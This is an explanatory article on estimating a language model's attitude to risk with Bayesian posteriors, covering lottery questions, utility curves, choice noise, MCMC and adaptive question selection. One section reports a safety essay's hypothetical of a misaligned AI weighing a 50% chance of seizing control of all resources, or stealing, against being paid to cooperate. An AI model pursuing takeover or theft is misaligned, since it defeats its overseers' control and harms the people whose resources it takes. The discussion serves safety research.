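# Measuring an AI system's attitude to risk with a Bayesian posterior

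## What is a risk attitude, and why measure one in an AI system?

A risk attitude is how a decision-maker weighs the average payoff of an option against the spread of its possible outcomes. Economists have long measured it in people, mostly by asking them to choose between gambles with stated odds. Researchers now ask similar questions of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. A model's answers can vary when a question is repeated, so a natural way to report the result is a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the attitudes that could have produced the answers. This distribution is fairly easy to compute, but it is harder to know whether it describes anything stable in the system.

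Measuring an AI system's attitude to risk has become a practical matter because people now hand AI systems decisions that involve risk. Suppose a user asks an assistant to invest $10,000 for the long term and states no preference about risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, reproduce a brokerage's comparison of model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. A conservative mix of stocks, bonds and cash would have turned $10,000 into $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14.0%. An aggressive mix would have reached $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Financial knowledge alone does not settle which one the assistant should buy, because investors differ in how much loss they will tolerate, but the assistant will still buy something. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that people who delegate cannot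 specify their preferences for every unforeseen decision, so the economic question about language models becomes "whose preferences they impose".

### One gamble, three attitudes

In economics, a lottery is an option with stated outcomes and stated probabilities. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered language models a lottery with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing, where tokens were the play money of a choice game. The lottery's expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens.

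Expected value doesn't measure how widely a gamble's outcomes are spread. Clatterbuck and her co-authors compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

To find out how a chooser weighs spread, an experimenter can offer sure amounts in place of the lottery. Mikaelson and colleagues offered every whole number from 5 to 15 tokens. Most choosers would gamble rather than accept a very small sure amount and would take a very large one, and somewhere between lies the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the lottery. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Someone who would just as soon have 8 tokens as the gamble has a risk premium of 2, which is the expected payoff that person gives up for certainty.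 A positive premium marks a risk-averse chooser, a premium of zero a risk-neutral one, and a negative premium a risk-seeking one. (Some papers subtract the other way round, Mikaelson and colleagues among them in places, so that a negative figure there means aversion.)

Risk aversion comes in degrees, and a risk-averse agent can still accept some gambles. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

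### Putting a number on it

Expected utility theory expresses the degree of aversion as the bend of a curve. The curve, called a utility function, assigns a value u(x) to each payoff x. The chooser averages these values instead of the payoffs themselves, and picks the option with the highest average. A common choice of curve is the power function

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

where the single number r measures risk aversion. (At r = 1 the natural logarithm takes its place.) With r = 0 the curve is a straight line and the chooser is risk-neutral. With r above 0 it flattens as payoffs grow, so the second ten tokens add less value than the first ten. With r below 0 it steepens.

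For the 20-token gamble at r = 0.2, the utility of 20 tokens is 20^0.8 / 0.8, or about 13.73. The utility of nothing is 0, so the gamble's average utility is 6.87. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount with that same utility, which is 8.41 tokens. For any r below 1, it equals 20 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)).

| r | Certainty equivalent (tokens) | Risk premium (tokens) | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 11.22 | −1.22 | seeking |
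| 0 | 10 | 0 | neutral |
| 0.2 | 8.41 | 1.59 | averse |
| 0.4 | 6.30 | 3.70 | averse |

As r approaches 1, the certainty equivalent of this gamble falls to zero, because an agent with that curve would take any sure amount, however small, over a gamble that might leave it with nothing. With a power curve, multiplying every payoff by the same factor also multiplies the certainty equivalent by that factor. If every payoff is a hundred times larger, the certainty equivalent at r = 0.4 becomes 630, still 31.5% of the top prize.

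Within expected utility theory, r is best understood as a compact description of what someone chooses, rather than why. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person who prefers a small certain sum to a slim chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may simply have no use for the large sum, and the choice alone does not reveal which. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, describes a character, Bob, who values every extra cent equally but will pay only 10 cents for a coin flip on a dollar. A power curve fitted to that price gives r of about 0.70, even though his utility for money is linear by stipulation, so describing his attitude to risk requires a different theory of choice.

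### The Holt and Laury list

The best-known way to measure r in people is a list of ten choices. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to choose in each row between a safer option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The probability of the higher prize is the same under both options, and it rises from 1/10 in the first row to 2/10 in the second and so on, until the higher prize is certain in the tenth. Option A has the higher expected value in the first four rows, by $1.17 in row one and $0.16 in row four. Option B has the higher expected value from row five, where the difference is $0.18. A risk-neutral person therefore picks A four times and then switches to B. Switching later indicates risk aversion, and switching earlier indicates risk seeking. Even the most cautious person should choose B in the last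 row, where it pays a sure $3.85. The experimenters drew one row at random and paid out the option the person had chosen there, so any of the ten choices could affect the payment.

If people follow a power curve, the number of safe choices they make narrows r to a range: −0.15 to 0.15 for four safe choices, 0.15 to 0.41 for five, and 0.41 to 0.68 for six. These ranges are wide enough that two people with r = 0.2 and r = 0.4 would give the same ten answers, even though their certainty equivalents for the 20-token gamble differ by more than two tokens.

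Adding up Holt and Laury's bands gives these shares of their participants, who were undergraduates, business students and some business school faculty:

| Payoffs | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, paid in cash | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 times higher, hypothetical | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| 20 times higher, paid in cash | 81% | 13% | 6% |

Most people, then, are risk-averse, but how risk-averse they are depends on the stakes. The average number of safe choices in the main sessions rose from 5.2 at low stakes to 6.0 when the experimenters multiplied the cash payoffs by 20, and it reached 7.2 among the 18 people whose payoffs were multiplied by 90. A power curve with a fixed r predicts no change. Hypothetical payoffs of the same size produced no such rise. The answers were also somewhat noisy. On their first list, 28 of 212 people switched back from B to A at least once, which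 no value of r can explain unless some choices vary at random. Measured risk aversion also depends on the list itself. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, found that removing some rows systematically lowered it.

### How a language model produces an answer

A person tires of answering the same question. A language model can answer it thousands of times, and what the repeats mean depends on how the model produces text. It does so piece by piece, each piece being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Engineers call these pieces tokens as well, so "text token" is the clearer name beside a gamble paid in tokens. At each step the model processes all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every text token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw from those probabilities picks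 the next text token. The model adds it to the text and repeats the step. If z_i is the score of text token i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ).

The number τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose a prompt asks for the letter A to take 8 sure tokens or the letter B to take the gamble, and suppose A's score exceeds B's by 1 while every other text token has a negligible score. The model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Temperature changes how often B appears, but A remains the more likely answer. Fifty answers sampled from this prompt would include about 37 A's at a temperature of 1. Near zero, all fifty would be A, and an experimenter could not tell a narrow preference from an overwhelming one.

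Buchanan and Foster used this mechanism. Their prompts describe two portfolios, for instance one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%, and require a single letter in reply. The difference between the two letters' scores determines the odds of the model choosing one over the other. The researchers read the scores directly from open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, but had to estimate them for closed commercial models by repeatedly sampling their replies.

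Many systems write out some reasoning before they answer. Each step of that reasoning is partly random, so the share of A's reflects which considerations the model happened to write down, as well as the scores at the moment of choice.

### Whose attitude does a test measure?

Depending on its wording, a lottery question can measure an AI system's own risk attitude or the attitude it attributes to the person it serves. The system's own attitude is the pattern in its choices when the payoff is described as going to the system itself. Mikaelson and colleagues used the same gamble to measure both, asking models in one condition to choose for themselves and in another to choose for a human by estimating what that human would prefer. The results differed for some systems. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, switched to the sure amount 1.82 tokens earlier for a person than for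 itself, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made no meaningful distinction.

An AI system can be wrong about the risk attitude it imputes to a person, because there is a real person to compare it with. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two models' answers on lottery tasks with those of survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models chose more cautiously than the people they were simulating, though OpenAI's o1-mini came closer than the other. An assistant with that bias would put too much of a client's money into bonds, even though its answers suggested it was following the client's wishes. A system's own risk attitude can only be checked against more of that system's behaviour.

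A chooser can, without contradiction, have one attitude to risk with its own resources and act on another when choosing for somebody else. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay on AI safety by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives the example of hedge fund traders. Most are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers design bonuses to make them trade the fund's money in a more risk-neutral way.

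In language models, the two attitudes are only partly separate. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose risk-aversely at low stakes and found that the caution partly carried over to choices about money for a user. Dhoot and colleagues trained models on a written character description whose traits include being "risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". In the models that took up the character most readily, the training affected choices about another user's money less than choices about computing time. Measuring one attitude therefore gives some evidence about the other, but is a poor substitute for measuring the other directly.

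### Why anyone would want to know

Clatterbuck and her co-authors argue that an AI assistant needs to know its user's attitude to risk. They imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree that restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B, that the chance of getting a table at A is about 50%, and that a table at B is certain. Nate tries A, but Kate, who is more risk-averse, books B. They have the same values and beliefs, so an assistant that knew only those could not book correctly for both. Most people are risk-averse, but to different degrees, so an agent with a single built-in attitude to risk will sometimes act in ways its user would not endorse.

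The authors do not think an agent should always copy its user's attitude to risk. They borrow three positions from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. On the deferential view, someone who acts for another person should adopt that person's attitude. On the permissive view, any reasonable attitude will do, including the agent's own. On the required view, an outside standard fixes the attitude. Deference suits an AI system that represents its user, for instance by writing emails and arranging meetings in the user's name. It suits a retirement fund less well, because a saver who takes the safe option at every step will very probably end up with far less money, and a self-driving car should not copy a reckless driver's attitude.

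Whether an AI agent should defer to its user's risk attitude depends largely on why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose an adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and happens to win. If caution is only a means to having money, the client has lost nothing. If the client also cares about not being exposed to such risks, the gamble harmed them even though it paid off. Clatterbuck and her co-authors see the first view as leaving room for developers to set the agent's attitude, and the second as favouring deference. Measurement is useful in either case. A developer who wants deference has to compare the agent's choices with the user's, and a developer who sells a menu of fixed agents has to tell buyers how cautious each one is. For the investor who stated no preference, Clatterbuck and her co-authors cite the philosopher Lara Buchak, who holds that anyone choosing for a person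 of unknown attitude should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

The safety argument concerns the AI's own attitude to risk, which affects how much people would have to offer it to cooperate. Forethought's essay considers a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, that believes it has a 50% chance of seizing control of all resources. If it is risk-neutral in resources, it would prefer to cooperate only if offered more than half of everything. Suppose instead that its utility over wealth w in dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), a curve that levels off quickly. This AI values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, as Dhoot and colleagues calculate. It would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of everything, so people could afford to pay it to cooperate. The argument fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to succeed in seizing control than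 to be paid.

It also needs a utility curve of the right shape, which the power function lacks. An AI with r = 0.4 values a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 6.30 tokens, which looks cautious. But the power curve ignores scale, so the same AI values a 50% chance of everything at 31.5% of everything. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. Forethought describes an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the coefficient of 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.07 the theft has the higher expected utility. Thornley and MacAskill therefore urge AI companies to start by measuring how risk-averse their systems already are.

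## How do answers to lottery questions become a posterior?

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the experimenter believes about the chooser's risk attitude before asking anything. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a chooser with a given attitude would have given the answers that came back. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every attitude and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior. With r, the bend of the power curve, as the measure of attitude, the rule is

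p(r | answers) = p(answers | r) × p(r) / Σ p(answers | r′) × p(r′),

where the sum runs over all the attitudes under consideration. That sum is the average probability of the answers under the prior, so an attitude gains probability if it made the answers more likely than average, and loses probability if it made them less likely.

### From an attitude to the probability of an answer

If choosers never wavered, r would predict every answer exactly. They would gamble whenever the certainty equivalent exceeded the sure amount, and a single answer out of line would rule an attitude out for good. Real choosers do waver. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's risky choices are consistent only about 75–85% of the time. The likelihood therefore needs a choice rule that turns an attitude into a probability.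 A simple one is

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(CE(r) − s)/σ)),

where s is the sure amount, CE(r) is the gamble's certainty equivalent for a chooser with attitude r, and σ is the choice noise, measured in tokens. When the certainty equivalent equals the sure amount, the chooser gambles half the time. When it is higher by one σ the chooser gambles 73% of the time, and when it is higher by three σ, 95%. As σ shrinks towards zero the rule becomes a sharp switch, and as σ grows every choice approaches a coin flip.

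The formula follows if the chooser values each option with a random error, picks the option that seems better at that moment, and makes errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale σ. The difference between two such errors has exactly the S-shaped distribution in the formula. Chen and Liu base their method on the same assumption. The formula is also the softmax from the previous section with two options, using CE(r) and s as the scores and σ as the temperature. But an estimated σ reflects everything that makes the answers vary, not only the temperature at which a language model runs.

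Many researchers compare utilities in the choice rule instead of token amounts. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for instance, fits language models' choices with the utility of the gamble minus the utility of the sure option. But a difference in utilities can shrink towards zero as risk aversion grows, and Buchanan and Foster cite a proof that such rules can fail to identify the attitude to risk. Token amounts have an advantage here because the certainty equivalent of the 20-token gamble falls steadily as r rises towards 1.

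### Two answers, three attitudes

Suppose that r can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, that each value has a prior probability of one third, and that σ is 1 token. The chooser first takes a sure 9 tokens over the gamble on 20 tokens, and then takes the same gamble over a sure 7.

| Step | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent (tokens) | 10 | 8.41 | 6.30 |
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
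| Probability of taking a sure 9 | 0.269 | 0.644 | 0.937 |
| Posterior after the first answer | 0.145 | 0.348 | 0.507 |
| Probability of gambling against a sure 7 | 0.953 | 0.804 | 0.332 |
| Posterior after both answers | 0.236 | 0.477 | 0.287 |

For r = 0, the certainty equivalent is 1 token above the sure 9, so the probability of gambling is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 and that of taking the sure amount is 0.269. Multiplying the three likelihoods by the prior of one third gives 0.090, 0.215 and 0.312. Dividing each by their sum, 0.617, gives the first posterior, about 0.15, 0.35 and 0.51. The most risk-averse attitude now has the highest probability, because taking a sure 9 over a gamble worth 10 on average is evidence of risk aversion.

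The first posterior serves as the prior for the second answer. Multiplying it by the new likelihoods gives 0.139, 0.280 and 0.168, which add up to 0.586, and dividing by that total gives about 0.24, 0.48 and 0.29. The most averse attitude becomes less probable because a chooser who values the gamble at 6.30 tokens would turn down a sure 7 only one time in three. Reversing the order of the two answers would give the same final posterior, since the likelihoods are multiplied together.

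### A continuous range of attitudes

r can vary continuously instead of taking only three values. The sum in Bayes' rule then becomes an integral, which a computer can approximate by repeating the arithmetic on a fine grid of r values.

Bland (2026), in *Estimating my students’ risk preferences in Stan*, recommends a normal prior for r with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.36. He calibrated it to Holt and Laury's experiment, where three-quarters of the people who played for low cash stakes had an r between −0.15 and 0.68. Combining this prior with the two answers above, and keeping σ at 1, gives a posterior with a mean of 0.21. Its 95% credible interval, the range that leaves 2.5% of the probability on either side, runs from −0.19 to 0.51. That is about half the width of the prior's interval, which ran from −0.44 to 0.98. It is still wide, since the gamble is worth about 11 tokens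 to the chooser at one end and about 5 at the other.

A much vaguer prior on r, chosen to give the data more influence, can build in strong assumptions about behaviour. If the standard deviation is ten times larger, at 3.6, the prior puts 42% of its probability on r above 1, where the 20-token gamble is worth nothing to the chooser. It puts another 36% on r below −1, where the chooser would turn down a sure 14 tokens. That leaves only 22% for values between −1 and 1, where Holt and Laury found most people.

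An experimenter can instead base an informative prior on what is known about other choosers. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2022), in *Behavioral welfare economics and risk preferences*, estimated individuals' risk attitudes this way and found that the method changed their assessment of people's insurance purchases. A version that learned the prior from the whole group worked reliably with far fewer choices from each person. The prior for a new language model could likewise be based on earlier models. A prior based on human undergraduates is harder to defend for a language model, and an experimenter who uses one should check how much the result changes with a different prior.

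### When the noise is unknown too

So far σ has been fixed at 1 token, but nobody knows in advance how noisy a chooser is, and repeating one question is not enough to find out. A chooser with r = 0.2 and σ = 1 takes the gamble over a sure 8 about 60% of the time, and so does a chooser with r = 0.05 and σ = 4. A second question, with a sure 6 instead, distinguishes them because the first chooser gambles 92% of the time and the second 71%.

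Joint estimation treats r and σ as two unknowns with a joint prior. *The Utility of Reliability and Survival* (2009) gives a common reason for treating them as independent in the prior, which is that the ability to tell gambles apart has no obvious connection with a taste for risk. Suppose that σ may be 0.5, 1 or 2, that r may again be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, and that all nine combinations are equally likely beforehand. After the same two answers, the posterior for r depends on the noise:

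| Choice noise | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| σ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| σ = 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| σ unknown | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

The two answers are strong evidence for r = 0.2 if the chooser is precise, but very weak evidence if it is erratic. The last row is the average of the three above it, weighted by the posterior probability of each σ, which is called marginalising over σ. The weights here are all still close to one third, because two consistent answers give almost no evidence about noise. Two inconsistent answers give more. For example, a chooser with r = 0.2 might choose the gamble over a sure 9, then choose a sure 7 over the gamble. It would be about eleven times as likely to do this with σ = 2 as with σ = 0.5.

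*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together for three language models. It studies how the models weigh their own payoff against other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment, but the method also applies to risk. The researchers gave each model 500 scenarios in each of three games and repeated 100 of them ten times, partly to measure how much its choices vary. Joint estimation predicted unseen choices better than assuming perfect planning.

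They also allowed for lapses, occasional choices that have nothing to do with the options' values. With a lapse rate of ε, the probability of gambling becomes (1 − ε) × P(gamble) + ε/2. This limits how far a stray answer can shift the posterior. Without lapses, at σ = 1, a chooser with r = 0 would be 36 times as likely as one with r = 0.4 to gamble rather than take a sure 12. With a lapse rate of 5%, the factor falls to about 5.

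### Simulating the posterior

A grid works well for two unknowns, but each additional unknown multiplies the number of grid points, and Abels and colleagues estimate five decision parameters besides the preferences themselves. They therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior with a random walk. In the simplest form of the Metropolis–Hastings method, the walk starts at any pair of values for r and σ, and the computer picks a nearby pair at random. It then gives each pair a score, the prior times the likelihood. If the new pair has the higher score, the walk moves there. If the new pair has a lower score, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the new score divided by the current one. When the walk doesn't move, the computer counts the current pair again.

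In the first example, leaving out the equal priors gives r = 0.2 a score of 0.644 × 0.804 = 0.517 and r = 0.4 a score of 0.937 × 0.332 = 0.311. A proposed move from 0.2 to 0.4 succeeds with probability 0.60, and the reverse move always succeeds. In the long run, the walk visits the two values in the ratio 0.517 to 0.311, which is also the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels out of the comparison, so the computer never has to calculate it.

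The output is a long list of (r, σ) pairs. Ignoring σ leaves the marginal posterior for r, and converting each r into a certainty equivalent gives a posterior in tokens. Neighbouring pairs resemble each other, so analysts usually discard the early part of a walk and run several walks from different starting points to check that they agree.

In Bland's exercise, students in his class each made ten decisions about how much of a small endowment to put into a risky asset. He estimated r and choice precision for each student with Stan, a free program for Bayesian computation. The credible intervals for r were wide, which he attributes to the small number of decisions. Two students invested everything in all ten rounds, and their intervals lay entirely below zero. Anyone with a negative r should invest everything, so the task cannot measure how far below zero r is, and the prior largely determines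 where those intervals end. The published code for the individual students uses a different prior from the one described in the text. Its prior is a normal distribution with a mean of about −0.69 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts three-quarters of its probability on risk seeking.

### What a credible interval assumes

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the attitude, provided that the prior, the utility curve and the choice rule are right and that the answers are independent of each other given r and σ. By contrast, if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed the more familiar 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

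More answers narrow the interval for r whether or not the assumptions hold. Mikaelson and colleagues asked for 50 draws at each of eleven sure amounts, 550 answers in all. For a chooser that followed the rule with r = 0.2 and σ = 1, that many answers would narrow the interval to about 0.17 to 0.23. The interval would be just as narrow if rewording the question moved r by 0.3, because the calculation has no term for variation between wordings.

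A narrow interval can also be wrong because of how the chooser breaks ties. A chooser might always take the option with the higher expected value and, when a sure 10 ties with the gamble, always take the sure 10. It would gamble in every draw up to a sure 9 and in none from 10 upwards. Under the choice rule, a risk-neutral chooser should split evenly at the tie, so 50 sure answers in a row there would have a probability of less than one in a thousand trillion. Values of r between 0 and 0.13, combined with very little noise, fit the answers far better. The posterior would therefore put almost all its probability on mild risk aversion, even though the chooser only has a habit of breaking ties one way. Mikaelson and colleagues avoid this error because they count a fitted switching point of 9.49 tokens as perfect risk neutrality.

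### What a posterior adds to a single estimate

If both answers are free of error, the chooser switches somewhere between 7 and 9 tokens, which puts r between 0.13 and 0.34. With the human prior and σ = 1, slightly less than half of the posterior probability lies in that range.

Maximum likelihood allows for error and picks the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable, without using a prior. With σ fixed at 1, the estimate for the two answers is r = 0.24, where the certainty equivalent is 8 tokens, midway between the sure amounts. With σ free, two answers are too few to give a single best estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as σ approaches zero, and in the limit every r between 0.13 and 0.34 fits perfectly. The same problem occurs even in large datasets when a language model answers the same way in every draw.

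Mikaelson and colleagues deal with it by adding a small penalty on large coefficients, which works much like a weak prior. They fit the same S-shaped curve but estimate the certainty equivalent directly, without r, because they think research on language models doesn't support a single stable utility function. Their interval contains every certainty equivalent that a statistical test at the 95% level does not reject. This method requires fewer assumptions than a posterior for r, but it provides less information about gambles the model has not faced.

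Chen and Liu extend maximum likelihood to estimate a whole utility curve along with the size of the error. They assume only that the curve rises, never gets too steep and bends towards risk aversion. They prove bounds on how far the estimate can be from the truth after a given number of choices, and test the method on a simulated investor. The assumption about the bend is reasonable for an investor known to be cautious, but it makes the method in this form unsuitable for testing whether an AI system is risk-averse, because the estimated curve could never be risk-seeking.

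A developer can answer more questions with a posterior than with a single best estimate. In the continuous example, the probability that the chooser is risk-averse rises from 77% to 88% after the two answers. The probability that it is more averse than r = 0.4 falls from 36% to 12%, while the probability that it is more averse than r = 0.2 hardly changes, from 58% to 55%. These probabilities also help the experimenter choose the next question.

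A posterior also predicts choices that nobody has observed yet. In the three-attitude example, the probability of gambling against a sure 8 is 0.88 for r = 0, 0.60 for r = 0.2 and 0.15 for r = 0.4. Weighted by the posterior, the prediction is

0.236 × 0.881 + 0.477 × 0.601 + 0.287 × 0.154 = 0.54.

Using only the most probable attitude would give 0.60, because it ignores the chance that the chooser is much more risk-averse. The same posterior predicts that the chooser would take a gamble on 40 tokens over a sure 15 about 67% of the time. That prediction is less reliable, since it assumes that the power curve holds with the same r at larger stakes and that the noise stays at 1 token.

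An analyst can check a posterior by comparing its predictions with people's actual choices. Bland's fitted predictions almost perfectly matched the choices of the two students who always invested everything, and matched a third student's fairly well. They did badly for the rest, including two whose investments had followed an orderly pattern. The power curve itself probably caused the poor predictions for those students, as Bland suspects.

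### Estimating the curve without choosing its formula

Gaussian-process utility elicitation drops the power curve. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. The heights of the curve at any set of payoffs follow a joint normal distribution, and heights at neighbouring payoffs are closely correlated, which keeps the curve smooth. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2020), in *GaSPing for Utility*, use a correlation between payoffs a distance d apart of

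c(d) = (1 + √5 d/γ + 5d²/(3γ²)) × exp(−√5 d/γ),

where the data determine γ, the distance over which the heights stay similar.

The method takes points on the utility curve as its data. Utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for 20 tokens. If a chooser values a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 8 sure tokens, then 8 tokens have a utility of 0.5. If the chooser also values a 50% chance of 8 tokens at 3 sure tokens, then 3 tokens have a utility of 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over curves that pass through these points, or near them if the answers are noisy, with more uncertainty between the points.

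The curves are smooth enough to have a second derivative, which measures their bend, so the posterior gives a probability at every payoff that the curve bends towards risk aversion. A chooser could be risk-averse over small amounts and risk-neutral over large ones, which no single value of r can express. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian, 2018), a longer version of the work, gives the formulas for this calculation.

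Gu and his co-authors tested the method on the gambling answers of 48 participants in an earlier experiment. For each person, they hid four of the eleven points on the curve for losses and three of the seven on the curve for gains, predicted the hidden points from the others, and repeated this 500 times with different points hidden. The table shows the average squared error, in units of 0.0001.

| Method | Losses | Gains |
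|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 8.9 | 0.74 |
| Straight lines between the points | 9.7 | 0.82 |
| Power curve | 15 | 1.1 |
| Exponential curve | 17 | 1.1 |

The Gaussian process's error was about 40% lower than the power curve's for losses and about a third lower for gains. Most of that improvement came from giving up a fixed formula, since joining the points with straight lines did almost as well. But straight lines don't bend between the points, so they are a poor guide to risk attitude. In simulations with noisy answers, a standard classification based on straight lines labelled most consistently risk-averse or risk-seeking choosers as mixed, while the Gaussian process usually classified them correctly.

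In a second dataset, unrelated to risk, students at Duke University had rated 20 courses by interest, teaching quality and average grade. The Gaussian process predicted the average ratings with a squared error of 0.0017, compared with 0.0056 for the better of two ways of fitting an earlier formula.

In the longer paper, the method did worse than straight lines in two simulations that had only four points and a deliberately unsuitable average curve to start from. The method doesn't require the curve to rise, so it gives some probability to curves on which more money is worse than less. It also needs points on the curve, whereas a language model gives choices, so an experimenter would first have to estimate several certainty equivalents and then account for the uncertainty in those estimates when fitting the curve. Going straight from choices to a posterior over unrestricted curves is harder,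 and Chen and Liu say this difficulty is why most Bayesian work keeps to a limited set of outcomes.

### Fully probabilistic design

Fully probabilistic design, another Bayesian approach, developed by Miroslav Kárný and his colleagues, uses a probability distribution to express the preferences themselves rather than beliefs about them. *Agent's Feedback in Preference Elicitation*, by Kárný and Siváková, describes an ideal distribution over everything that might happen, including the agent's own actions. It gives high probability to what the user wants, low probability to what the user dislikes, and none to what the user forbids. The agent then picks the strategy whose actual distribution of results has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal, which is the average of ln(actual probability / ideal probability), weighted by the actual probabilities. The user can mark the results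 from 1 to 5, and the system adjusts its settings to earn better marks. In the worked example, the 0.48 on r = 0.2 is an experimenter's degree of belief about a chooser, and more answers would change it. A 0.48 in an ideal distribution would mean that the user wants something to happen 48% of the time, which could remain true however much anyone learned about the user.

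## Which lottery questions are worth asking?

After its two answers, the three-attitude example has a posterior of 0.24 for r = 0, 0.48 for r = 0.2 and 0.29 for r = 0.4. The experimenter can now choose another sure amount to offer against the gamble on 20 tokens. Offering 1 token would hardly change the posterior, because all three attitudes predict that the chooser will gamble. Offering around 8 tokens would be much more useful, because the attitudes predict different answers.

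### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a posterior is:

H = −Σ p(r) × log₂ p(r).

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one attitude has all the probability. With three attitudes, it is highest when they are equally probable, at 1.58 bits. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its predicted probability.

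In the example, the entropy is now 1.52 bits. The two answers have barely reduced it because they shifted the posterior in opposite directions. Suppose the experimenter next offers a sure 7.5 tokens. The probability that the chooser will gamble is 0.62. If it gambles, the posterior will become 0.35, 0.54 and 0.11, with an entropy of 1.35 bits. If it takes the sure amount, the posterior will become 0.05, 0.37 and 0.59, with an entropy of 1.19 bits. The weighted average is 1.29 bits, so the expected gain is 0.23 bits.

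Offering a sure 3 tokens would yield only about 0.01 bits of information. If the chooser took them, the probability of r = 0.4 would jump to 0.81, but that would happen only about one time in eighty. Otherwise, the chooser would gamble and the posterior would stay almost the same.

| Sure amount (tokens) | Chance of gambling, r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | Averaged over the posterior | Expected gain (bits) |
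|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.982 | 0.918 | 0.574 | 0.834 | 0.14 |
| 7.5 | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.231 | 0.625 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.731 | 0.356 | 0.063 | 0.361 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.119 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.03 |

The expected gain peaks near 8 tokens, in the middle of the three certainty equivalents of 6.30, 8.41 and 10. A question with an unpredictable answer may still be of little use, because the uncertainty may come from noise. If σ were 4 tokens instead of 1, the answer at 7.5 tokens would be close to 50/50 under every attitude, and the expected gain would fall to 0.02 bits. Without noise, the best question is the one that splits the posterior most nearly in half, and it can yield at most one bit.

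### DOSE

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018) built a survey method on this calculation in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* and called it Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE). A computer starts from a prior and asks the available question with the highest expected information gain. It updates the posterior with the answer and repeats, stopping after a set number of questions or when the posterior is narrow enough.

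Their version estimates together the bend of a power curve, loss aversion (the extra weight a person gives to a loss compared with a gain of the same size), and how consistently the person chooses. The researchers didn't let the computer ask anyone the same question twice, which it would eventually have done to estimate consistency more precisely.

Allowing for error makes DOSE more robust than simple bisection, which halves the range of possible values after each answer. Suppose bisection is used to find the certainty equivalent of the 20-token gamble, and the first question offers a sure 10 tokens instead. A chooser with r = 0.2 and σ = 1 should take the sure 10, but will gamble about one time in six. After that mistake, bisection searches only between 10 and 20 tokens, so it can't reach the correct value of 8.41 however well the chooser answers later. DOSE would only lower the probability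 of that value, and later answers could raise it again.

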